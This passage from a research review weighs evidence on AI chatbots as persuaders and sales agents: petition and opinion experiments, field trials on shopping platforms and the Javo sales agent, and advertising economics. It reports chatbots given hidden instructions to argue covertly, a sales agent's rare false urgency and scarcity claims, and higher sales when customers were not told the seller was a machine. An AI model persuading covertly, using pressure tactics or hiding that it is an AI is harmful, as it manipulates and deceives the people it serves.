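In a second set of experiments, reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot try to persuade people to sign real petitions, which required a name and email address. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, people also gave the petition's sponsor 8 pence more from a bonus, or 12 pence more when the bonus was between £2 and £4. When they could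 switch a donation from the sponsor to another charity, they were 11.3 points more likely to leave it with the sponsor. The additional giving resembles market expansion, and keeping donations from going to another charity resembles diversion.

The bonus gifts rose by only 4.9% of the bonus, compared with 21.3% in the Save the Children experiment. One likely reason is that the Save the Children chatbot asked for money, while this one asked for a signature. The charities and models also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

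The petition experiments also give a reason not to predict sales from opinion studies. Instructing the chatbot to provide information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for producing signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a combination of all the strategies. Across 15 versions of the chatbot in the first experiment, the correlation between changing opinions and producing signatures was only 0.05, but with so few versions the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5.

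Opinions changed most among people who had opposed the petition or were undecided, but signing rose most among people who already supported it. A visitor reading about a coffee machine at night is more like the supporters, so a sales agent may only need to get her to buy, not change her mind, though she might have bought later anyway.

### Why the pooled estimates differ

Recent meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies, seem to conflict on how persuasive AI is. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found an average effect of 0.02 standard deviations, which is close to zero. A November 2026 review by Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg, cited by Velez and colleagues, found that AI conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials.

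These averages aren't directly comparable, because Hölbling and colleagues measured the difference between AI and human persuaders, while the conspiracy trials measured how far AI changed beliefs. If a chatbot and a salesperson each persuaded ten in a hundred visitors to buy, the effect would be zero by the first measure and ten percentage points by the second.

The experiments also differed. Hölbling and colleagues covered only seven studies with 12 comparisons, and seven of those comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation. Some used GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT. According to a summary of *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, such messages move opinion by about 2 to 4 points out of 100, about as much as messages by ordinary people. In the *Science* experiments, a message written by GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation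 with it moved opinion by 3.6 points more.

The subject matters too. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated* reports that six-minute chats about the 2024 US presidential candidates moved support by nearly 4 points. People's existing knowledge of the candidates may have limited the effect. Differences of this kind accounted for about three-quarters of the variation between the results that Hölbling and colleagues pooled, and chance explained the rest. The average of such varied results is therefore a poor guide to the effect of any particular chatbot, especially one that sells coffee machines.

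Huang and Wang's older meta-analysis of 121 experiments, *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, also found AI and people about equally persuasive, but it included studies of robot journalists and AI doctors. The newer head-to-head experiments, which used stronger models and full conversations, favor AI.

### Whether repeated exposure adds up

Velez and colleagues also tested hidden persuasion over time. They built a general-purpose chatbot, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups. For one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on basic income whenever it could do so naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary version, and one of those groups had the openly persuasive conversation at the end.

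Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of the one open conversation. Support for the monthly payment shifted by 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after the open conversation. The plausible range for the 1-point shift is −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero.

The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users in the covert group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers had added an economics news story and suggested economic topics on the home page. When the subject came up, the chatbot spent a median of 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

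More exposure didn't make the chatbot much more persuasive either. The third of users whose habits gave it the most opportunities to persuade them had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their opinions didn't change any more. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew over time.

Timing accounts for part of the gap between 1 and 21 points. People in the open conversation answered the questions right afterwards, while users in the covert group might have last seen the argument weeks earlier. Among users whose conversations offered an opening for the subject within 24 hours of the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, nearly three times the overall figure. Those users differ from the rest in what they chose to talk about, so this is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

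The shortage of chances to mention a product hardly matters for a shop's own sales agent, because the visitor has come to ask about one. The study's findings apply better to a general assistant that slips brands into conversations about other things. Few ChatGPT conversations involve products a person could buy, so most of those mentions would be brief and made when the person isn't about to buy anything.

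People in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by about 0.11 standard deviations. They didn't use it less during the study, but they were being paid to have ten conversations a week. Ordinary users could leave, which gives an assistant's operator some reason for restraint.

General distrust would weaken persuasion but not end it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, told some participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party before it corrected a misconception they held about economic policy. The warning reduced the correction's effect by 28%. The correction was accurate, so distrust made accurate advice less effective too.

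### How fast the effects fade

Researchers have measured how much persuasion fades by asking people the same questions again later. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues waited longer. Velez and colleagues ran a shorter test in which a chatbot praised social media to people who were paid to discuss it.

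| Conversation | Effect at once | Effect later | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on social media | 0.168 standard deviations | 0.101 standard deviations | 3 weeks |
| AI on UK policy | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | about 10 months |
| Human persuader on UK policy | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (could be zero) | about 10 months |

About 60% of the effect was left after three weeks, 40% after a month and 15% after ten months. The fading seems to slow down, because if the effect kept shrinking by 60% a month, almost nothing would be left after five months. These figures come from different experiments, so the pattern is only approximate.

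When Hackenburg and colleagues offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, earlier conversations with the AI or a canvasser had no detectable effect on how much they donated. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) reports a similar result among people who posted toxic comments on Reddit. Many were willing to talk in good faith with a chatbot, and a sizable minority reflected on their behavior, but their later behavior didn't measurably differ from that of a control group.

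For a one-time sale, the chat's effect only has to last until the customer pays. Fading gives the seller a reason to close the sale within the chat, for example with an offer that ends at midnight. It also affects whether the buyer is glad later. Suppose the visitor to the coffee machine shop valued the larger machine at $450 before the chat and $560 after it, and paid $520. If her added enthusiasm faded as political opinions do, she would value the machine at about $494 a month later and $466 after ten months. In practice, using the machine would probably affect her opinion more than anything the chatbot told her.

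Subscribers can keep paying after the persuasion wears off. A shopper talked into a $15 monthly coffee plan may lose most of her enthusiasm within weeks and still pay $180 over the year if she doesn't get around to canceling. A shop that sells single bags of beans has to persuade her again for each order, unless she likes the coffee.

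## Field trials in working online shops

Field trials are A/B tests on a company's real customers, so they can show how often ordinary shoppers open a chat and what they then buy with their own money. The experiments described so far can't show either, because their participants were recruited.

### Seven experiments on one platform

Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, analyzed seven trials that a large international shopping platform ran between September 2023 and June 2024. One of the five researchers worked for the platform and two had advised it as consultants. They had detailed data on five of the trials:

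| Use of AI | Change in sales | Change in conversion | Change in spending per buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answering questions before a sale | +16.3% | +21.7% | −4.5% |
| Translating and refining searches | +2.9% | +1.2% | +1.5% |
| Writing product descriptions | +2.1% | +1.3% | +0.8% |
| Writing push messages to phones | +1.6% | +3.0% | −1.3% |
| Rewriting titles of Google ads | −4.5% | −2.3% | −2.3% |

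Chance could explain every change in the last column, the changes in sales from push messages, and all the results for ad titles. For the other two trials, the researchers had only the platform's own estimates. The platform estimated that AI raised sellers' success rate in payment disputes by 15% and that using AI to translate live chats between customers and staff raised satisfaction by 5.2%.

Only the first trial tested a conversation before a sale, and the platform said that chatbot was meant to give accurate and detailed answers, not to close sales. The trial covered 44,614 people who had asked about a product. About two-thirds of them got the chatbot and the rest got an automatic notice that no service was available, so the 16.3% reflects the effect of getting an answer compared with getting none.

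The platform also tested human agents. These approximate levels follow from the effects that Fang and colleagues report:

| Who answered | Share who bought | Average spending per person asking |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6.0% | $1.69 |
| Human agent | 7.4% | $1.89 |
| Chatbot | 7.4% | $1.96 |
| Chatbot, with human agents for unresolved questions | 7.8% | $2.11 |

Customers who got the chatbot spent 3.7% more than those who got a human agent, but the plausible range is from 6% less to 14% more. Most of the benefit seems to come from answering customers' questions at all, so a shop that already does this should expect much less than a 16% increase.

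The other trials also suggest that AI helps most where the existing service is poor. AI-written descriptions raised sales by 6.5% for products with fewer than 50 words of text, but had no detectable effect on products with longer descriptions. The search trial covered Arabic, Japanese and Polish, languages that the platform's older translation system handled badly. Shoppers with the AI version looked at about 1.5% fewer products before ordering, which suggests they found what they wanted sooner.

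Companies that already use machine learning to choose which products to display report smaller gains from newer AI. In *Merge and Branch* (2026), adding a language model to the recommendations of a US platform with more than 100 million users raised sales per user by 0.4%. A similar test in *RedMall* (2026) found a 1.1% rise. *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (2026) reports that using a language model to reorder the listings in a property-search chatbot increased scheduled visits by 4.8%.

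### More buyers, but not larger orders

The chatbot on the international platform brought in more buyers without making the average order larger. The plausible range for the change in order size is from a 12% fall to a 3% rise. Amazon and Walmart report much larger orders from people who use their assistants, but neither comparison used random assignment. The platform's trial tested a different chatbot on orders averaging $27, so it can't rule out an effect of the retailers' assistants on order size. It does show how little order size can change when the two groups are comparable. However, the additional buyers may place small orders, which would hide an increase among the others.

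Sales rose most among people who had bought little on the platform before. Fang and colleagues suggest that inexperienced shoppers gain more from help because they have more trouble searching and know less about the products. The same result would appear if inexperienced shoppers were easier to persuade. The platform didn't share the chat transcripts, so the researchers couldn't check what the chatbot had told people. They conclude that they can't separate the effects of information and persuasion with their data.

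### How they reach $5 per consumer

Fang and colleagues estimate that the four uses of AI with positive effects were worth between $4.63 and $5.18 a year in additional sales per consumer. They multiplied each effect by the number of times the trial would fit into a year. The higher figure is

0.274 × 6 + 0.0648 × 40.6 + 0.0104 × 52.1 + 0.001005 × 365 ≈ $5.18.

The chatbot added 27 cents per person in a two-month trial, or $1.64 a year if every consumer asks a question before buying about once every two months. On Ctrip, a Chinese travel platform, only 6% of users had tried the AI assistant by July 2025, according to *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (2026). If only 6% of consumers used the chatbot that often, it would add about 10 cents a year per consumer.

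The largest part of the $5 figure, $2.63, is for search. It comes from applying the result for three poorly served languages to everyone, and could plausibly be anywhere from about $0.13 to $5.13. The total is therefore a rough estimate of what one platform might gain, possibly at other shops' expense.

### A trial of an agent trained to sell

Javo is a conversion-optimized agent, unlike the platform's chatbot, which was a service tool. Its developers fine-tuned an open model on 4.6 million commercial conversations, then used preference training to favor replies that came before a booking, a sales lead or a stated intention to buy. They also trained it not to invent discounts or product claims. *Selling in the Wild* reports a trial of Javo on 100 websites from May to September 2026. Its author, Benjamin Tannenbaum, founded and runs the company that sells Javo, and many of the sites came through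 his network of clients and agencies.

The sites included furniture shops, hotels and language schools. The trial randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to Javo, to the general-purpose model GPT-5.2 in an identical chat window, or to no agent. Twenty sites also had a group served by their own staff. Tannenbaum set out the results he expected before seeing the data:

| Comparison | Result | Plausible range | Expected |
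|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per visitor, Javo against no agent | +10.0% | +5.1% to +14.9% | +3% to +9% |
| Conversion, Javo against no agent | +8.0% | +4.1% to +11.9% | +2% to +7% |
| Conversion among people who chatted, Javo against GPT-5.2 | +21.6% | +16.9% to +26.3% | +8% to +25% |
| Revenue per visitor, Javo against GPT-5.2 | +16.9% | +11.2% to +22.6% | +1% to +4% |
| Conversion among people who chatted, Javo against human staff | +0.5% | −5.0% to +6.0% | −5% to +15% |

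The revenue figures are intention-to-treat effects, which average over everyone offered an agent, including the 92% who never typed a message. They are the right measure for a shop deciding whether to install an agent.

Javo converted 11.26% of the people who chatted with it, almost the same share as the human staff (11.20%). A conversation with Javo cost 6 cents, 1.8% of the $3.40 cost of one with a human. The 6 cents is the cost of computing and monitoring, not the price a shop would pay for the service.

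Javo also stayed within the limits that Tannenbaum had set for harm to customers. The return rate was 4.0% with Javo and 4.1% with no agent, the booking cancellation rate was 11.9% compared with 12.2%, and the complaint rate was 0.18 per thousand visitors compared with 0.20. Auditors found false urgency, false scarcity or invented popularity in 0.01% of Javo's messages.

Javo held about 452,000 conversations in the trial. If it wrote four messages in each, even the low rates found in the audit would mean about 2,700 messages with an unsupported claim and 180 with a prohibited pressure tactic.

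The low rates also depended on deliberate training. In simulated sales conversations, a version of Javo trained without the rules scored 7.13 out of 10, slightly higher than the final version's 7.01. On a separate test of following store policy, the version without the rules scored 58%, compared with 65% for the model before sales training and 73% for the final version. This supports the concern from the training experiments that learning to sell can weaken other good behavior, and it suggests that developers can prevent this with a small loss in sales performance.

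### Whether Javo's figures fit together

If revenue without an agent is 100, Javo's 10.0% gain brings it to 110. Javo also earned 16.9% more than GPT-5.2, so revenue with GPT-5.2 must be about 94 (110/1.169), which would mean GPT-5.2 reduced the shops' revenue by about 6%. A chatbot could do this by distracting people who were about to buy, but the platform's chatbot had raised sales when the alternative was no answer. The trial assigned some visitors to GPT-5.2 and others to no agent, so Tannenbaum could have compared the two groups directly, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

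The 16.9% difference in revenue is hard to explain. Visitors saw the same button and greeting with both agents, and about 8% of each group started a chat. The other 92% had no reason to behave differently, so the whole difference must come from the people who chatted. They bought 21.6% more often with Javo than with GPT-5.2. If their orders were the same size with both agents, this 8% of visitors would have to account for 0.169/0.216, or 78%, of all the revenue in the GPT-5.2 group. Even at the most favorable ends of both plausible ranges, their share would be 43%.

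People who open a chat buy more often than others, but probably not that much more. The trial's planners assumed that 22 in every thousand visitors would convert. About 81 of those thousand chat, and if 11% of them convert, they place about nine orders. On these rough figures, people who chat account for a little over a third of orders, and Javo's advantage over GPT-5.2 in revenue per visitor should be about 7%. Larger orders among Javo's customers could explain some of the gap, but the paper gives no figures for order size.

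The comparison with no agent is easier to believe. An 8.0% rise in conversion means about two extra orders per thousand visitors, so if nine people per thousand buy after a chat with Javo, about seven of them would have bought anyway. The paper also divides the 10.0% gain by the share of visitors who chatted to get a 124% increase in their spending, but this assumes they would otherwise have spent no more than the average visitor.

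Another detail suggests careless reporting. The margin for deciding whether Javo was about as good as human staff should have had one value, set in advance, but the paper gives two. The planned margin allowed Javo's conversion to be up to 10% lower in relative terms, while the results use 7%. The conclusion holds with either margin, because the plausible range for the difference goes no lower than −5.0%.

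The paper reports the same sample size, 8.2 million visitors, for its analysis of 85 sites and its analysis of all 100. An appendix refers to a "Registered Plan", though the paper claims no registration. The paper is dated October but deducts refunds made up to 30 October, which leaves at most a day for the final analysis. Javo may well have increased sales, but these problems and Tannenbaum's financial interest are reasons to treat the 10% figure as a company's estimate until someone else repeats the trial.

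### Telling customers that the seller is a machine

Both agents in the Javo trial introduced themselves as AI. An older experiment suggests why a seller might prefer not to. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, studied more than 6,200 customers who received scripted sales calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. They were customers of a financial services company, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*. When customers weren't told that the caller was a machine, the chatbot sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. Telling them before the conversation reduced purchases by more than 79.7%.

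Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt and saw it as less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Luo and colleagues attribute the fall in sales to prejudice, because the chatbot was just as competent whether or not customers knew what it was. Sales fell less when the disclosure came later or the customer had used AI before. A company that tested only for sales would therefore have delayed the disclosure.

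In the Javo trial, disclosed AI matched human staff, so the penalty may have shrunk as people became used to chatbots. But the two trials are not directly comparable, because the 2019 customers received an unsolicited call, while Javo's visitors saw that the chat was with an AI and chose to write to it. Visitors who dislike chatbots could ignore the chat window, so the comparison with human staff leaves them out.

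### What returns and complaints can show

Most sales records end with the purchase, so returns are one of the few signs of whether buyers were glad they bought. On the international platform, sales rose and returns fell by 3.9% among people who saw AI-written product descriptions, which suggests that the descriptions helped people choose.

Returns also fell by 11.4% among people in the push-message trial, but this result is harder to believe. Only about 40% of them received AI-written messages, so a change in wording would have had to cut those recipients' returns by about 28%.

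The results for the chatbot are less certain. Only 3,076 people in that trial bought anything, and the plausible change in the return rate ranges from a 9% fall to a 13% rise. The average could also conceal a higher return rate among the additional buyers. For every 100 people who would have bought without the chatbot, about 122 bought with it. If the first 100 returned products at the usual rate, the other 22 could have returned them about 75% more often without pushing the average outside that range. Javo's limit on returns was looser still. The trial allowed the overall return rate to rise by half a percentage point. With 8% more buyers, the extra ones could have returned products more than two and a half times as often as everyone else before the rate rose that much.

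People also keep many things they regret buying. Suppose a shopper pays $27 for a lamp from abroad, and returning it would cost her $10 in postage and time. She will keep it if it is worth more than $17 to her, so the return rate misses losses of up to $10. It also misses losses when a shopper is steered to a slightly worse product. If she pays $27 for a lamp worth $30 to her when another at the same price was worth $35, she has lost $5 but has no reason to return it.

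Complaints are an even weaker measure of steering, because people complain only about what they notice. In the e-book experiment, fewer than a quarter of readers reported any bias when the chatbot was persuading them openly. Ratings have a similar weakness. On the international platform, buyers who had used the chatbot gave slightly more positive ratings, but only a third of buyers left a rating, and they did so without knowing what else they could have bought.

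Both trials could also have missed problems that appeared later. Fang and colleagues tracked returns for a year, which covers the usual return period but would miss a coffee machine pump that fails in its second year. The Javo trial counted refunds only until 30 days after it ended. Neither trial measured whether customers came back or trusted the shop less.

Sellers can also use AI to resist refunds. In the platform's trial on payment disputes, AI gathered evidence and wrote letters for sellers when customers asked to have a charge reversed. Sellers had previously left more than half of these disputes unanswered. Presumably, some of the customers who lost to sellers using AI had made false claims and others had valid ones. A fall in successful refunds after a company adopts AI could therefore mean that customers are happier or that they have more trouble getting their money back. Researchers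 would need to ask the customers to find out which explanation is right.

### Why a trial within one shop can't detect diversion

The coffee machine shop's randomized trial doesn't record what visitors do after they leave. However many visitors the shop tests, it can't tell whether the additional buyers would otherwise have bought from a rival or bought nothing.

A long trial can at least show whether purchases just happened sooner. Javo's visitors stayed in the same group for up to five months, so someone without an agent who came back to buy three weeks later still counted as a buyer. The platform's search and description trials lasted only seven to nine days each. Fang and colleagues found no sign that shoppers cut back on other purchases on the same platform, but they couldn't see what people bought elsewhere. They say they can't attribute all the added sales to market expansion.

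Diversion can also occur inside the trial and exaggerate the result. Suppose a hotel has one room left, and a visitor with the agent books it minutes before a visitor without the agent would have. The group with the agent gains a booking and the other group loses one, but the hotel has still sold only one room. The Javo trial's plan included repeating the analysis excluding the dates when hotels and rentals sold out, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

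Payment records from every shop would show whether the additional buyers had switched from a rival, but not what happens when the rival installs its own agent or cuts its prices. To learn that, researchers have to vary how many sellers use agents.

### Varying the share of sellers across markets

Economists have already used a two-stage randomized design in another setting, job counseling in France. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) tested whether counseling young graduates creates jobs for them or only helps them get jobs that others would have gotten. The researchers randomly chose what share of eligible people in each of 235 areas would be offered counseling (none, 25%, 50%, 75% or all), then randomly chose who in each area would receive the offer.

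J-PAL's *Counseling and Job Placement for Young Graduate Job Seekers in France* reports that after eight months, people offered counseling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than people in the same area who weren't offered it. But those without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have such a job than people in areas with no program. The net gain for those offered counseling was therefore only about 0.4 points, which could be due to chance. An ordinary trial, with no comparison areas outside the program, would have reported the 2.5-point difference as a success. In the most competitive job markets, the loss to those without an offer was 7.7 points. After a year, people offered counseling no longer had an advantage over others in their area.

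Researchers could apply the same method to sales agents by randomly choosing what share of sellers in each market gets one. The effect on average sales when a share s of sellers has agents would be

s × A + (1 − s) × B − C,

where A is average sales at shops with agents, B is average sales at the other shops in the same market, and C is average sales in markets with no agents. The difference B − C shows how much business the other shops lose.

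In the kettle market, each shop that adopts an agent gains ten sales, eight of them from rivals. Suppose five of the ten shops adopt one, and each takes its eight sales evenly from the other nine shops. If every shop started with 100 sales, those with agents end up with about 106 and those without about 96. A trial comparing the two groups would find an advantage of almost 11 sales, but the average gain across all ten shops is only one. If all ten extra sales were new to the market, the shops without agents would still sell 100 kettles each.

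Cai and Szeidl (2022), in *Indirect Effects of Access to Finance*, used such a design with 3,173 small firms, mostly shops and service businesses, in 78 local markets in a Chinese city. A loan officer offered a new type of loan to 80% of firms in some markets, half in others and none in the rest. The offer raised a firm's sales by about 10%, but having all its competitors receive the offer lowered them by about 9%. The offers had little effect on the markets' total sales and no detectable effect on total profits.

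Customers were better off, however, because firms used the loans to improve quality and cut costs, and they charged lower prices. By Cai and Szeidl's estimate, the loans returned 60% a year to society, mostly through benefits to customers. If sales agents gave people better advice, they could likewise improve welfare without increasing total sales. A trial would therefore need to measure prices and ask customers about their purchases as well as count orders.

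Growth by some firms doesn't always hurt the others. *Growing Markets through Business Training for Female Entrepreneurs* (McKenzie and Puerto, 2021) reports a trial with a similar design in Kenya. Three years after the training, the trained businesses were selling more, their competitors had suffered no significant loss, and total sales in the markets had grown. For sales agents too, it is therefore necessary to measure how much of the added sales is taken from competitors and how much is market growth.

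Online shops make this difficult because they often compete across a whole country. Crépon and colleagues warned of a similar problem in a 2012 presentation, noting that displacement in a very large market could be spread too thinly to detect. If a coffee machine shop takes eight sales from a thousand rivals, each loses less than a hundredth of a sale on average. Researchers could instead treat product categories as separate markets, giving agents to every seller of coffee machines, half the sellers of kettles and none of the sellers of toasters. A large platform could run such a trial and observe sales by all its merchants, but it would still need outside data to see how many sales they took from shops elsewhere.

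## Market-wide evidence from advertising

Researchers have studied the effects of advertising across hundreds of brands, whole countries and, in one case, a German state where grocers had to stop printing ads. Trials of sales agents haven't reached that scale. The advertising studies show how persuasion by many sellers can add up, cancel out or lose money, but the comparison is limited because conversations differ from advertisements.

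### What a typical brand gets for its money

A brand's advertising elasticity is the percentage by which its sales rise when it advertises 1% more. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) estimated the elasticity of television advertising for 288 established US consumer brands, such as Diet Coke. The median was 0.014, counting sales up to a year after the ads ran. At that elasticity, doubling a brand's advertising raises its sales by about 1%.

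The median brand sold $341 million of goods a year and spent $10.5 million on television ads. For a brand with those figures, 10% more advertising would cost $1.05 million and bring in about $477,000 in sales. If the manufacturer keeps 30% of that as profit, it earns $143,000 and loses 86 cents of each additional dollar it spends. Shapiro and colleagues calculated that more than 80% of the brands were losing money on their last dollars of advertising. About a third earned a positive return on their advertising as a whole, though for most brands the estimate was too uncertain to tell a profit from a loss.

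Companies advertise more where and when they expect to sell more, which makes advertising look more effective than it is. To reduce this bias, the researchers compared the same stores over time and adjusted for seasons and national trends. They estimated advertising's effect from the remaining variation in advertising, much of which comes from brands buying television time in bulk and well in advance. With these adjustments, the median elasticity fell from 0.030 to 0.014. *Leveraging Large Scale Granular Single Source Data for TV Advertising* (2025) reports a similar bias in household data, where uncorrected estimates were 55% too high.

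Shapiro and colleagues also estimated how ads for a brand's top competitor affected the brand's sales. If the advertiser's gains came entirely from a rival of equal size, the estimate would be about −0.014. The median was +0.003 and the mean −0.003, so there is no sign that ads generally take sales from competitors. But the estimates for individual brands varied so widely that they reveal little about any one market. About 10% of brands clearly lost sales when the competitor advertised, and another 10% clearly gained.

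A brand might gain from a rival's ad because the ad reminds people of the whole category. *Ads as Cues* (Bordalo, Burro and colleagues, 2025) found evidence for this in 20 heavily advertised product categories. Ads worked partly as memory cues, and their effects spilled over to other products, especially those with similar ads. A sales agent that recommends one kettle and offers to put it in the basket gives other kettles less chance to benefit in this way.

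### Why sellers often can't tell whether ads work

Shapiro and colleagues suggest that companies keep paying for unprofitable ads because managers would look bad if their campaigns proved useless, or because managers wrongly believe that advertising usually works. The returns on advertising are also hard to measure. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analyzed 25 randomized trials of online ads by large US retailers and financial firms. The median plausible range for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. With a range that wide, a campaign that seemed to return 20% might have lost 30% or gained 70%.

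Their 2013 draft, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, explains the problem with a typical retail campaign. It cost 14 cents per person. If half of each sale was profit, the campaign had to add 35 cents in sales per person to earn a 25% return. But purchases averaged $7 per person, with a standard deviation of $75, because most people bought nothing and a few bought a lot. For a trial with N people in each group, the expected number of standard errors between the effect and zero is

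√(N/2) × 0.35/75.

With a million people in each group, this is 3.3, which is clear evidence of an effect. With 100,000, it is 1.0, which could easily be due to chance. Even the larger trial shows only that the ads had some effect. The median retail trial would have needed to be 61 times its actual size to distinguish a 10% return from breaking even.

Comparing purchases by people who saw an ad with purchases by people who didn't avoids this uncertainty but gives the wrong answer. Lewis and Rao quote the president of comScore, a company that supplies data to advertisers, who called this comparison "straightforward" and used it to report a 300% improvement. Amazon's and Walmart's spending figures for their assistants are based on the same kind of comparison.

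Online ads increase sales for many companies. In *Learning, Sophistication, and the Returns to Advertising*, Tadelis, Hooton and colleagues (2023) report a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which advertising significantly increased revenue and the number of purchases. They also found that some advertisers were much better than others at earning a return on their ads, so the average return is a poor estimate of what a skilled seller can achieve.

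### What happened when grocers stopped printing ads

A ban on advertising applies to all competitors at once, so it can show market-wide effects that a trial within one company can't. Gabel et al. (2024), in *The Effect of an Ad Ban on Retailer Sales*, studied a German state that temporarily stopped grocery retailers' print advertising during the COVID-19 pandemic. One national retailer's sales fell by 6% compared with its sales in a neighboring state. Household purchase records showed no effect on the market as a whole.

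This matches the kettle market when nearly all the extra sales come from rivals. The retailer's leaflets had been winning customers who, without them, still needed groceries and bought them elsewhere. The leaflets may still have mattered to shoppers, since they announced the week's special offers and made prices easier to compare.

The result is weaker evidence for other products. People can postpone buying a coffee machine indefinitely, for example, so advertising could affect total sales more. The ban was also too short to show whether habits would change over years, and pandemic rules may have affected the two states differently.

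Less effective advertising can also hurt buyers by weakening competition. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Deisenroth and colleagues, which found that US markets became more concentrated and prices rose after a shock made digital ads less effective. This finding fits the informative view of advertising.

### Whether advertising raises household spending

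Lewis and Rao estimated that US advertisers would need $3,500 to $5,500 in additional sales per household each year to break even. Households can't easily spend that much more, so if advertising pays for itself, a large part of those sales must be diverted from other sellers. Some could still come from market expansion, which economists can look for by studying the spread of television.

From 1948 to 1952, US regulators unexpectedly stopped licensing new television stations, which left some counties with local service and others without. *Television American Consumerism* compares retail sales in the two groups and reports that sales grew in counties with television, which supports the view that television encouraged people to buy more. In *The Role of Television in Household Debt*, Baker and George found that households with early access borrowed more for durable goods, but their total non-mortgage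 debt was no higher. These households seem to have changed what they borrowed for rather than borrowed more overall.

Television can also create customers. Thomas, in *Was Television Responsible for a New Generation of Smokers?*, used television's staggered arrival in US cities to show that it caused people to start smoking. New smokers expand the tobacco market, so a company that judged by cigarette sales would count this harm as a success. All three studies measure the effect of television as a whole, though, and viewers may have copied what they saw in the programs as well as in the ads.

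Modern advertising can also change total spending, at least briefly. *Political Advertising, Expectations, and Household Consumption* (Couture, Smit and Zamarripa, 2026) compared counties on either side of television-market borders. When political ads with a positive economic message increased by one standard deviation, weekly spending on nondurable goods rose by 0.24%. Counties with more older and low-income residents responded more strongly. The ads worked by changing how people felt about the economy and weren't selling a product, so the result doesn't show that product ads increase total spending.

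Economists have also tried to estimate the total with models of the whole economy. In a simplified form of the model by Molinari and Turino, in *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption*, demand for a brand is

base demand + g(own advertising) − γ × g(rivals' advertising),

where g is the number of sales that a given amount of advertising brings in, and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much of one brand's gain its rivals lose. If every brand advertises equally, (1 − γ) × g remains. For the kettle shops, g is 10 and γ is 0.8, which leaves two sales each.

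They estimated the model from US data for 1976 to 2006. In the long run, advertising raised consumption by 6.79% and hours worked by 11%, and it left households worse off because the extra work outweighed the extra goods. This harm follows largely from the model's assumption that ads make people dissatisfied with what they already have and never give them useful information. They also note that earlier studies of national advertising and consumption over time were inconclusive.

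*Style over substance?* (Cavenaile, Celik and colleagues, 2024) reached the opposite conclusion about welfare. In its model, a firm's ads make its own product seem better and all its competitors' products seem worse. More productive firms advertise more, which moves sales toward firms that can make goods cheaply. Removing all advertising would lower welfare by 0.86%. The immediate loss would be 3.64%, but firms would put more into research, and faster growth would make up for most of it.

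Cavenaile and colleagues nevertheless favor taxing advertising. A tax would reduce spending on ads that cancel each other out, while the more productive firms would still advertise more than the others. Their model suggests that the effect of sales agents on buyers depends on which shops gain the most customers. Even agents that only move customers between shops could benefit buyers if they work best for shops with good products and low costs, but they would hurt buyers if they work best for shops willing to mislead people.

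### National advertising and life satisfaction

Spending figures can't show whether people are happier with what they buy. *Advertising as a Major Source of Human Dissatisfaction* (Michel, Sovinsky and colleagues, 2019) combined national advertising budgets with surveys from 1980 to 2011, in which about a million people in 27 European countries rated their satisfaction with life on a four-point scale. When a country's advertising spending rose, life satisfaction tended to fall significantly afterwards.

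Michel and colleagues describe two ways advertising could affect well-being. It can help people make better choices or make them want things they can't have. Their result suggests the second effect is stronger. The relationship between advertising and well-being remained after they adjusted for people's personal and economic circumstances, lasting differences between countries, changes common to all countries in a given year, and the business cycle.

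In a briefing on the study, the researchers call the result a "large negative correlation". This doesn't prove that advertising makes people less satisfied, because advertising budgets weren't assigned at random. A country where advertising is growing quickly may also be getting more commercial television, easier credit or greater inequality, any of which could lower satisfaction.

Even if satisfaction falls after advertising rises, advertising may not be the cause. Molinari and Turino found that US advertising rises and falls with the economy, so advertising may peak shortly before a downturn that would lower satisfaction anyway. Adjusting for the business cycle reduces this problem but may not remove it. The large number of respondents also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because everyone in a country shares the same advertising total in a given year. That leaves at most 864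 country-years to compare (27 countries × 32 years), and neighboring years are much alike.

### Facebook with and without ads

A randomized experiment avoids these problems, though its question is narrower. Since 2013, Facebook has withheld ads from the newsfeeds of a random 0.5% of its users. In 2022, Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed 53,083 users in 13 countries, some who saw ads and some who didn't. They asked each person whether they would give up Facebook for a month in exchange for a random amount between $5 and $100. A small random sample of those who accepted had the chance to do so for real money.

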